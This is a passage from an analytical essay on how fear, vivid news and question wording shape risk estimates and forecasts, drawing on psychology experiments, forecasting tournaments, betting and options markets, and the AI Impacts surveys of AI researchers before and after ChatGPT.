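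Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, tested this on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, two months after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) describe the procedure in a companion paper, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*. The team randomly assigned each person to a fear, anger or sadness group. The fear group wrote about what frightened them most about the attacks, in enough detail to frighten a reader, and then received a picture and an audio clip warning of anthrax and bioterrorism. The anger group wrote about what angered them and received material about people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The sadness group received material about a pregnant widow.

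Everyone then estimated the probability that each of eight events would happen to them, and to the average American, in the next 12 months. Five events concerned terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were routine risks, such as catching flu. The fear group gave higher estimates of terrorism risk than the anger group. People who were already afraid also gave higher estimates than people who were already angry, and Lerner and colleagues calculate that differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of the gap between women's higher estimates and men's. A year later, the team induced fear and anger again in part of the sample and got the same result.

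The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether fear raised the estimates, anger lowered them, or both. The fear group's material also included a warning about anthrax, and two of the five terrorism questions were about how likely people were to take antibiotics for anthrax and to check their mail for suspicious items. Someone who had just heard the warning had a reason to give higher answers, whatever they felt.

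Mandel and Vartanian's experiment avoided both problems. In 2006, they showed 120 students in Toronto a three- to four-minute film clip and told them that the clip and the questions afterwards belonged to separate studies. One group saw a frightening scene from *The Silence of the Lambs*, another saw a scene from *My Bodyguard* chosen to make them angry, and the third saw abstract shapes. Average fear, on a scale from 0 to 8, was 4.60 after the frightening scene and 0.79 after the shapes. The students then rated the threat posed by either Osama bin Laden or George W. Bush. Neither fear nor anger significantly changed the ratings.

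This result casts some doubt on the earlier findings but is too weak to overturn them. With 40 students per emotion, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences of about 0.8 points or more on the seven-point threat scale. Mandel and Vartanian also acknowledge that asking people to rate their emotions before they judge a risk may weaken the effect. They found that students who felt worse overall saw more threat, but the correlation was only 0.24, and the experiment didn't assign overall mood at random.

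The evidence that fear raises judged risk is stronger than the evidence that anger lowers it. Mandel and Vartanian cite a 2006 study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues on terrorism and natural disasters, in which more fearful people judged the risk of death to be higher, but anger made no difference once the analysis controlled for fear. In a 2020 meta-analysis of dozens of samples, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute found an average correlation of about 0.22 between fear and either higher risk estimates or more cautious choices, with wide variation between studies. Some of those studies measured fear rather than inducing it, so the average isn't purely a causal effect.

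If anger does lower risk estimates, a public warning about AI could change many people's estimates without changing the average. The warning would frighten some readers, while others might be angry with the companies or with the people issuing it. To detect this, a survey would have to ask people how they felt and report the spread of their estimates as well as the average.

### Vivid events and newspaper coverage

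The availability heuristic predicts a narrower effect than mood does, because a vivid event makes only similar events easier to recall. Much of the early evidence came from comparing people's beliefs about causes of death with official statistics. Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, found that people consistently overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones. People also consistently overestimated some causes and underestimated others that were equally common. The researchers traced these errors to several possible sources, including how often people encounter a cause of death and how memorable it is. Homicide, for example, gets a lot of attention and tends to be memorable.

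In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted the stories about causes of death in two American newspapers. They found about three times as many stories on homicide as on disease, although disease killed roughly 100 times as many people. People also tended to overestimate deaths from the causes that the papers covered too much. This correlation doesn't show that the coverage caused the errors, because editors may choose stories that readers already find gripping.

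The two errors would affect estimates of AI risk differently. If people overestimate small frequencies in general, their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe may be too high, but a constant error wouldn't make those estimates rise or fall over time. The second error could, because news coverage of AI changes from month to month.

In the survey after September 11, Fischhoff and colleagues also compared people who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center with those who lived further away. People nearby gave higher estimates of their own risk from terrorism, but the correlation was only 0.10 in size, so distance accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers. Distance was not significantly related to people's estimates of routine risks or to their estimates for the average American.

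The pattern differs from the general rise that Johnson and Tversky found. It looks more like a judgment that terrorists might attack the same area again, which would have little bearing on someone's chance of catching flu. But that doesn't explain why the relationship appeared among men, adults, white people and Republicans but not among women, teenagers, Black and Hispanic people or supporters of other parties, who had the same reason to worry if they lived nearby. People also choose where to live, so other differences between the two areas could have affected the comparison.

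### Headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect of AI news directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Critics of extinction warnings have argued that the warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Half of the 3,000 participants in the second experiment were from Britain, and all the other participants were in the United States.

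Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between treatment groups. Participants then rated several kinds of outcome. The main question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem.

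The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings, compared with the control group. The last column gives each change as a percentage of the scale's full range. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes a few false positives likely, so they also report p-values corrected for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected p-value | Share of the scale |
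|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | 7% |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 | 6% |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 | 3% |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | 4.5% |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 | 3% |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 | 2% |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 | 4% |
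| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 | 1% |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 | −5% |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 | 1% |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about existential harm. The effect was clear in both experiments that used the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale it was proportionally smaller and was not significant after the correction. Concern about immediate harms didn't fall consistently. The one sizeable drop, in the rated impact of those harms, just missed significance after correction and didn't recur in the next experiment. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce attention to present ones. In the third experiment, participants in every group, including those who had just read about existential threats, rated immediate harms from AI as more likely than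 existential ones.

In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by nearly two-thirds as much as the ratings for existential harm. This could be the sort of spillover that Johnson and Tversky found. But a reader who now thinks AI is more powerful also has good reason to think it can do more harm of every kind. A question about a danger unrelated to AI, such as floods, would have separated these explanations better.

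The results are hard to translate into a probability of catastrophe. The points on the scales don't correspond to percentages, so a rise of 0.28 could mean a move from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 20%. The main question also mixed what AI could do with what it probably will do. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this after the first experiment and added a separate question about how likely each outcome was within ten years. The answers about existential harms would be the closest equivalent to p(doom), but the article's main text reports the effect of the existential-risk headlines only on the answers about immediate harms.

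The control group read nothing, so part of the effect could come from the other participants having just thought about AI, whatever the headlines were about. Participants also answered soon after reading and did not return later, so the experiments can't show how long the increase lasted.

The campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, and argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily relate extinction to their own lives, so messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. This doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a headline can slightly raise someone's estimate of a risk without making them act on it.

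### From quick ratings to considered forecasts

None of these experiments asked people when AGI would arrive, and their results don't transfer easily to that question. Johnson and Tversky's subjects judged bad events, so a bad mood would be expected to raise their estimates. But some forecasters fear the arrival of AGI and others hope for it. Fear might make the first group expect it sooner, but there is no clear reason it would do the same to the second. Mood should therefore affect catastrophe probabilities more consistently than dates. If both optimists and pessimists moved their dates earlier after an AI release but didn't change their catastrophe probabilities, mood would be an unlikely explanation.

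The experimental evidence on extinction probabilities themselves concerns how the question is asked. In the 2023 experiment on college graduates, changing the question moved the answers far more than any headline plausibly could. This suggests many people have no settled probability for human extinction, so mood may affect their answers more than those of a forecaster who has worked one out.

Speed is another difference between these experiments and careful forecasting. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a later review by researchers who developed the affect heuristic, distinguishes fast, instinctive reactions to danger from slower analysis that uses logic and evidence. Most of the experiments recorded something close to the fast reactions, since people gave ratings within minutes and lost nothing by being wrong. A forecaster who spends an afternoon on a question and writes out the reasons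 has more opportunity to notice that a frightening story contained no new information. But more time doesn't remove the influence of feelings. In Finucane and colleagues' first experiment, 22 of the 26 students who had no time limit still gave risk and benefit ratings that were negatively correlated.

Experts' judgments of risk are also linked to their feelings. In the late 1990s, Slovic and colleagues asked British toxicologists to quickly rate how good or bad various chemicals seemed, and then to judge the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. At such a low dose, the risk should have been low for nearly every chemical. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to give higher risks to the chemicals they had rated as bad, with a median correlation of −0.50 between goodness and risk. The study didn't manipulate anyone's feelings, and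 toxicologists may dislike certain chemicals because they know them to be dangerous, but that knowledge can't easily explain such a strong relationship at doses this small.

Vivid wording can affect experts too. In an experiment that Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor published in 2000, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, and others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would. Of those who read the percentage, 21% refused to discharge him, compared with 41% of those who read the frequency. The two statements describe the same risk, but the second may make it easier to picture a violent patient.

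Some AI forecasters resemble the people in these experiments more than others do. A researcher who answers a survey question about extinction once, without being scored, is in much the same position as an experimental subject, apart from knowing more about AI. The position of someone who updates a Metaculus forecast for years, with a track record to protect, is very different. Combining many forecasts wouldn't remove the influence of a mood that the forecasters shared, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If a frightening story raised everyone's estimate by two percentage points, the average would also be two points too high, however many people answered.

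Forecasters can partly protect themselves by keeping records. In a Medical News Today (2005) interview about the follow-up to the September 11 survey, Baruch Fischhoff advised people to monitor their emotions and to judge past decisions from historical records instead of memory. For AI forecasters, that means recording what they expect and why. When the next model arrives, they can check whether it changed any of their reasons before they change their estimate.

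## How forecasters and markets outside AI respond to news

Researchers can check whether forecasts of elections, ball games and inflation move too much or too little, because the outcomes become known. Many of the people making these forecasts have practice or have money at stake, unlike most subjects in the mood experiments. If skill, money or averaging removed overreaction, we could put more trust in large shifts in forecasts about AI that had the same advantages.

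### Volunteers, bettors and an algorithm

Augenblick and Rabin ran their test, which compares movement in probabilities with the reduction in uncertainty, on a tournament in which 3,408 volunteers forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved about 20% more than they should have, and 64% of the volunteers showed some excess movement. The excess also persisted. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between their excess in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71, when it should be zero for consistent forecasters. Careless reporting probably doesn't explain the excess. To produce all of it, the errors in reporting would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when people's real beliefs were near 50%.

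The organisers recruited through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and paid people for taking part but not for being right. The result therefore shows that educated volunteers overreact, but not whether they would still do so if accuracy earned them money. When the organisers opened the tournament to the general public in a later year, the excess movement was larger. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the same test to a nationally representative survey of the wages people expected to earn, and found that movement was more than five times the uncertainty reduction.

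To study forecasts backed by money, Augenblick and Rabin used odds from Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against each other on sport. They treated the odds as probabilities and followed them during about 286,000 events. The probabilities moved only 4.6% too much, and 1.2% too much once the researchers removed very small trades. They also tested the baseball website FanGraphs, whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Its probabilities moved 7% too little. One possible reason is that the algorithm relies on games from the previous ten years, and the sport may have changed. Since even an algorithm can depart from the benchmark, a small departure doesn't prove a psychological bias.

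| Forecasts | Movement as a percentage of uncertainty reduction (100% if consistent) |
|---|---|
| The public on their own wages | 518% |
| Tournament volunteers on geopolitics | 120% |
| Betfair odds on sport | 105%, or 101% without very small trades |
| FanGraphs algorithm on baseball | 93% |

Having money at stake may explain why Betfair odds show less overreaction in the table. But the odds also combine many people's views, and a match ends within hours, while a geopolitical question can stay open for months. Either of these differences could also explain the better result.

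Combining forecasts improves accuracy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) tested many ways of combining them on data from geopolitical tournaments, and they attribute the improvement partly to reductions in both bias and noise.

In a four-year forecasting tournament, the more accurate forecasters tended to revise their forecasts often and in small steps. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found this by analysing more than 400,000 predictions, measuring separately how often people revised, how far they moved and how often they confirmed an old forecast instead of changing it. People more inclined to change a forecast than to confirm it also improved more over time.

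In a related experiment, which they describe in Scientific American, the researchers gave about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training in prediction. The trained group then made smaller and more frequent revisions than the control group, and its forecasts were more accurate. This shows that training can change how people revise, but not that smaller revisions caused the better accuracy, since the training could have helped in other ways. Small revisions also result partly from diligence, because someone who returns to a question every week has less new evidence to take in each time than someone who returns after six months.

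### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler then tested whether people's errors depend on how informative the news is. In their first experiment, they told 500 people the makeup of two decks of cards. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it. Participants estimated the chance that the card came from the first deck, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $100 bonus. If the first deck was 51% spades and the second was 51% diamonds, a spade had a 51% chance of having come from the first deck. If the decks were 95% spades and 95% diamonds, the chance was 95%.

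With the weakest evidence, people revised as if the card were more than twice as informative as it was, and with the strongest, as if it were about two-thirds as informative. The table shows the answers implied by the curve the researchers fitted to these results.

| Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

The overreaction to weak evidence is tiny in percentage points, while the underreaction to strong evidence is large. But a forecaster may see hundreds of weak pieces of evidence for every strong one, so the small errors can add up.

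Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but Augenblick and colleagues point out that they rarely used weak evidence. In every comparable study covered by a large 2019 review, a single piece of evidence pointed the right way at least 60% of the time.

Their explanation is that people can usually tell which way a piece of news points but only roughly how strong it is, so they treat all news as closer to average strength than it is. Consistent with this, almost everyone moved their estimates in the right direction, and 96% stayed at 50% when the card carried no information. People who scored better on a test of careful reasoning made smaller errors, and errors shrank with practice. A second experiment with 500 more people found the same pattern when the starting probability was a third or a quarter instead of a half.

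Card decks are an artificial setting, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as they learned whether each shot had gone in. A shot early in a game has little effect on a team's chance of winning, but a late one can have a large effect. Judged against estimates based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the appropriate weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it.

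Bettors made the same two errors with real money. In all five sports that Augenblick and colleagues studied on Betfair, the odds moved too much early in matches and too little near the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to the switching point in the experiment. The early excess was modest. Over one twenty-fourth of a match, it was equivalent to a price rising about three percentage points and then falling back for no reason. The near-perfect average for Betfair therefore came partly from opposite errors cancelling out.

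The stock market showed the pattern too. The researchers used prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to work out the probabilities traders gave to different index levels on a fixed date. Across 955 dates between 1996 and 2018, these probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before the date, and too little after that. Traders in this market have a lot of money at stake, so incentives alone don't remove the errors.

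The market evidence is less direct than the experiments. The researchers couldn't measure how informative each day's news was, so they used the time left as a substitute. Other biases, such as neglecting earlier estimates, can also produce excess movement. The evidence for their explanation is that they found the same switch in cards, basketball and finance.

### How an average can underreact when its members overreact

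Economists who study professional forecasts often use a different test, checking whether a forecast revision predicts the error that remains. If inflation tends to exceed the forecast after forecasters raise it, they raised it too little, and if inflation tends to fall short, they raised it too much. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) applied this test to the average forecast of US inflation. For each percentage point the average forecast had risen, inflation later exceeded it by about 1.2 points, which suggests strong underreaction.

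Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, tested both individual and average forecasts for underreaction and overreaction to news. They used 22 series of forecasts, on subjects such as growth, unemployment and interest rates, from two surveys of about 40 professional forecasters each. The average forecast moved too little in 17 of the series, clearly so in nine, while individuals' forecasts moved too much in 14, clearly so in eight. When the average forecast of nominal GDP growth rose by one point, growth came in 0.56 points above the new forecast. When an individual's forecast rose by one point, growth came in 0.22 points below it.

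Both results can hold because forecasters see different information. Suppose everyone starts by expecting growth of 2%, and it will in fact be 3%. Each forecaster then gets a private reading of future growth, so unreliable that they should move only a fifth of the way towards it. Instead they move three-tenths of the way, which is 50% too far. (Bordalo and colleagues estimate an overreaction of about that size.)

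| | Private reading | Best forecast from that reading | Forecast given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 7% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Second forecaster | −1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Average | 3% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

Both forecasters overreacted to their own reading, yet the average forecast rose by only 0.3 points. The two readings together supported a full point's rise, to 3%, but neither forecaster saw the other's reading. With many forecasters, the errors in their readings would largely cancel, and the average forecast would still be about 2.3%. Overreaction slightly improves the average here, since forecasters who made the best use of their own readings would have averaged 2.2%.

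The result depends on the readings being private. If everyone had seen the same reading of 7%, every forecast would have been 3.5% and the average would have overreacted as much as each individual. The professional forecasters in the surveys evidently weren't all responding to the same news, since for every series, fewer than 80% of them revised in the same direction in most quarters.

Random errors in reported forecasts could also make individuals appear to overreact, because a forecast that is too high by accident looks like an upward revision followed by a disappointing outcome. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions for one quarter with forecast errors for another, and still found overreaction.

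Unemployment and short-term interest rates were exceptions, because individuals underreacted when forecasting them. They mostly overreacted on long-term rates. Bordalo and colleagues also cite evidence that even the average forecast overreacts when stock analysts predict companies' long-term earnings growth. Together with the options data, this suggests that overreaction is more common when the outcome is far off or slow to become clear.

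### The tone of the news and surprises in inflation

Share prices offer a test of whether the tone of news coverage matters apart from its facts. If gloomy coverage contains real information, any fall in prices that follows should last, but if it mainly affects investors' mood, prices should recover.

Paul Tetlock (2007) measured the pessimism of a daily Wall Street Journal market column from 1984 to 1999. Share prices tended to fall the day after an unusually pessimistic column and recover over the following week. Diego Garcia (2013) studied New York Times columns from 1905 to 2005 and found a similar effect. It was concentrated in recessions, when a typical swing in tone (one standard deviation) predicted a change of about 0.12% in the Dow Jones index over one day, some of which reversed within days. These effects are small, and neither study randomly assigned the coverage, but the reversals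 are consistent with a passing mood.

News can also change a forecast in ways that its average doesn't show. On the exchange Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Separate contracts cover monthly inflation above 0.2%, above 0.3% and so on, so their prices together give a probability distribution. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) compared these distributions with the median forecast in Reuters polls of economists. It covered 46 releases of US consumer price inflation and 39 of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

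Angelini studied Kalshi forecasts made after the previous month's inflation had surprised economists. The average forecast stayed close to the new Reuters median, whether inflation had been higher or lower than expected. But when inflation had been 0.1 percentage points higher than expected, traders raised the probability that the next figure would exceed 0.3% by about 4.7 percentage points. The difference remained after Angelini adjusted for changes in the economists' own forecast. Traders also tended to spread their probabilities over a wider range of outcomes after large surprises.

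This doesn't show that traders reacted by the right amount. Their average may have stayed near the Reuters median because they copied it. But the higher probabilities of high inflation helped to predict which months would have it, so they reflected more than nervousness.

### Minor announcements and decisive results in AI

If AI forecasters behave like the people in these studies, they probably overreact to minor announcements and underreact to decisive results. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, and a lab makes an announcement that is 4% more likely if AGI will arrive by then than if it won't. Ten independent announcements like this should raise the probability to 27%, but someone who made the same errors as people in the card experiment would raise it to 35%. A single result that is 19 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 should raise the probability from 20% to 83%,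 but the same errors would raise it only to 65%. These figures assume that people judge AI news as they judged cards, which they may not.

The two errors should produce different patterns in the estimates. Estimates should jump after a minor announcement and then tend to drift back as people see how little it meant, whereas after a decisive result they should keep moving in the same direction for some time without much further news. To test this, a researcher would have to sort announcements into minor and decisive before looking at how the forecasts moved. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake any large jump for a response to important news.

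The strength of evidence also depends on the question. o3's FrontierMath result was strong evidence about the best score to expect in 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether AGI would arrive by 2035. Forecasters could therefore have underreacted to it in their benchmark forecasts and overreacted in their AGI forecasts. Most news about a distant event is weak evidence, so overreaction should be more common than underreaction in forecasts of AI timelines.

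Averaging forecasts may protect less against overreaction in AI than it does in economics. The professional forecasters' average moved slowly because they responded to different information, but nearly everyone who forecasts AI hears about a famous model release on the same day. If most of them overreact to it, their average will too. Less visible evidence, such as what engineers notice when they use a model at work, is more scattered, so the average could be slow to reflect it.

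The prediction is clearer for dates than for catastrophe probabilities, because Augenblick and colleagues' explanation assumes people know whether the news should raise or lower their estimates. A more capable model is clear evidence for earlier dates. But if it also behaves better than its predecessors, it is less obvious whether the risk of catastrophe has gone up or down. The same theory predicts that people will generally react too little when they are unsure of the direction. A release could therefore move dates too far while leaving catastrophe probabilities almost unchanged, even if it contained important evidence about both.

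## Surveys of AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts began in 2016, is the longest record of what AI specialists expect. One wave closed about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next opened ten months after. Between the two waves, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. If a change of mood moved the dates, it should also have affected some of the researchers' other answers.

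### Seven years of surveys

The 2016 wave had 352 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2019 a team led by Baobao Zhang surveyed a fresh sample of authors from the same conferences and went back to 49 of the 2016 respondents. The team invited 2,652 researchers to join the fresh sample, and 524 took part, according to Grace and colleagues.

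AI Impacts ran its second wave from 12 June to 3 August 2022. It invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the two conferences in 2021, and 738 replied. For the third wave, from 5 to 24 October 2023, it invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at those two conferences, at ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, and 2,778 replied. The questions stayed almost the same, so new wording can't explain the changes in the forecast dates.

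For each AI Impacts wave, the table gives the year by which the average curve reached 50% for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL). Each wait is the number of years from the survey to that date.

| Wave | HLMI date | Wait for HLMI | FAOL date | Wait for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |

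Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2060, so the expected wait became seven years shorter. Researchers whose view of AI had not changed would have moved the date later as the years passed without HLMI. The one-year change in the date is too small to interpret. Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to their code and data cleaning also moved the 2022 figure by one year, from 2059 to 2060.

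The FAOL date moved 28 years later over the same period. It is odd that the waits for two such similar events changed in opposite directions, which suggests that the FAOL date is an unreliable guide to changes in opinion. Fewer people also answer the FAOL question, with 774 respondents in 2023 compared with 1,714 for HLMI.

Between 2022 and 2023 both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. As a share of the wait, the shifts were almost the same, at 37% and 35%. Grace and colleagues tested both changes among the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, using a method that limits the influence of extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference as large as the one for HLMI about once in 10,000 surveys, and as large as the one for FAOL about once in 200.

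### Why the dates for concrete tasks moved so little

In both waves, respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee, writing a high school history essay that earns a high grade, or winning the World Series of Poker. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the median date moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

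This contrast could be a sign of mood. Someone excited by ChatGPT can easily move their estimate for a vague, distant event a decade earlier, but may be more careful about laundry, where they can picture what the machine still gets wrong. If opinions about concrete abilities had barely changed, a 13-year shift in the HLMI date would seem to reflect mood more than reasoning.

The comparison is misleading, however, because distant dates have further to move. Suppose the only change between the waves was that researchers in 2023 expected AI to progress 50% faster than they had in 2022. Every wait would then be a third shorter. The table shows how far each date would move.

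| Wait expected in 2022 | Date in 2022 | Wait expected in 2023 | Date in 2023 | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2025 | 2 years | 2025 | None |
| 6 years | 2028 | 4 years | 2027 | 1 year earlier |
| 12 years | 2034 | 8 years | 2031 | 3 years earlier |
| 39 years | 2061 | 26 years | 2049 | 12 years earlier |
| 141 years | 2163 | 94 years | 2117 | 46 years earlier |

A single change in the expected pace of progress could therefore move the forecast date for a task by one year, for HLMI by 12 and for FAOL by 46, which is close to what happened. The early part of the HLMI forecast also fits, since the wait for a 10% chance of HLMI fell from seven years to four, although the date moved only from 2029 to 2027.

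The calculation fits the task forecasts very well if respondents in 2022 expected a typical task to be about six years away. If they expected most tasks to take longer, the forecasts moved less than the calculation predicts. In 2023 respondents put all but two of the 32 repeated tasks within ten years, so the discrepancy can't be very large.

The 11 tasks that moved later are harder to explain. If the expected wait for every task had shrunk by a third, only tasks less than three years away would have moved later. Some of the 11 may have been that close, since the team kept every task from 2016 in the survey, even if AI could arguably already do it. Others could have moved later by chance. About 250 people gave dates for each task in 2023, and the 2022 wave had only about a quarter as many respondents, so its dates for individual tasks were less precise.

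The task forecasts therefore give little support to the idea that a change in mood caused the HLMI shift. The shift is also smaller than it sounds, because if the yearly chance of HLMI is constant, the estimated chance of HLMI within a decade rises only from 17% to 25%.

A general feeling that AI was speeding up could also have shortened every wait by the same proportion. To see whether researchers had been swept up in such a feeling, it helps to look at their other answers, several of which barely changed:

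- In 2022, 56% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. In 2023, 60% did.
- In both waves, the median respondent gave an even chance that a well-known argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. According to the argument, AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.
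- The share who thought that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research went from 59% to 55%.
- The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority went from 68% to 70%. It had been 49% in 2016, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT.

The question about progress in a respondent's own area covers their whole time in that area, so one remarkable year could change the answers only slightly. The other three questions are better evidence. A wave of excitement or alarm would probably have moved the answers to at least one of them further.

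So researchers' answers shifted mostly on questions about timing. This fits with researchers having learned something about the speed of progress, but months of reading that AGI was close could have had the same effect. The surveys can't separate these explanations, because respondents weren't asked why they had chosen a date.

### How the median risk could stay at 5%

Respondents in each wave assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Zhang's team used the same five outcomes in 2019.

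| Survey | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% |

Neither the two open letters on AI safety in 2023 nor the shift to earlier HLMI dates had a visible effect on the median risk estimate. Respondents could consistently expect HLMI sooner without raising their risk estimates, because the question had them assume that HLMI will exist at some point. Under that assumption, its arrival in 2047 instead of 2060 matters only if the world would be less prepared for it. If the question had been about the risk by 2050, the new dates alone would have been a reason to raise the answer.

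On the same question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome did fall, from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

The median didn't show this because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the middle respondent may be part of a large group that gave the same figure. In 2023, 42% of respondents answered below 5%, 38% answered 10% or more, and the other 20% were in between, presumably mostly at exactly 5%. The median stays in that middle group until half of the respondents are on one side of it. In 2022, 48% answered 10% or more, so the median was very close to leaving the group. If another 3% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the 2022 median would have been 10%, and the next survey would have appeared to show that researchers had halved their estimate of the risk.

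Rounding may also explain the 2% in 2019. Even a fairly small group of respondents could move the figure from 5% to 2% and back by preferring one round number to another.

Missing answers could explain part of the fall in the mean. Everyone was supposed to answer this question, but 24% of the 2022 respondents had no answer in the analysis, compared with 3% in 2023. If the missing respondents in 2022 were less worried about AI than the others, the 2022 mean was too high. But even if all of them would have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been about 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023. Missing answers could therefore explain at most about two-thirds of the fall in the mean. Under the same assumption, they could explain all of the fall in the share who answered 10% or more.

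Respondents in 2023 put more weight on moderate outcomes. The mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell, and that of extremely good outcomes fell slightly. These results don't fit a simple change in mood. If the open letters had frightened researchers, the probability of extremely bad outcomes should have risen. If ChatGPT had delighted them, the affect heuristic predicts a lower probability of bad outcomes and a higher probability of good ones.

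Knowledge of earlier surveys may also have made the answers artificially stable. The 2023 invitation linked to those surveys, whose results had been widely publicized, and anyone who remembered that the typical researcher said 5% might have given a similar number. This effect can't have been very strong for dates, because the HLMI estimate moved away from 2060.

### Different wording, different answers

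Each respondent also answered one of the three direct questions about extinction or severe disempowerment. One was about AI causing either outcome in any way, and another was only about AI doing so because humans were unable to control it. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Yet in 2023 the median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second.

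This is another effect of round numbers. On the general question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and on the question about control, 51% did. That difference of four percentage points between the groups was enough to double the median.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general question, well above the mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes of HLMI. One reason could be that the HLMI question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so they could raise one figure only by lowering others. Anyone comparing surveys that used different questions could mistake this gap for a change in opinion. The direct questions are also a poor measure of change between the 2022 and 2023 waves, because only 149 people answered the general one in 2022.

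Wording has larger effects on dates. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, the median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second group gave it a 30% chance within the same period. Researchers were randomly assigned to the groups, so a real difference in opinion is very unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and give them equal weight.

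The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, and it appeared in every wave. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Several differences between the questions could contribute to it:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. (The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs.)
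- When the team tested the questions, some people seemed to think of physical work only when they considered occupations, or to answer when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be possible.

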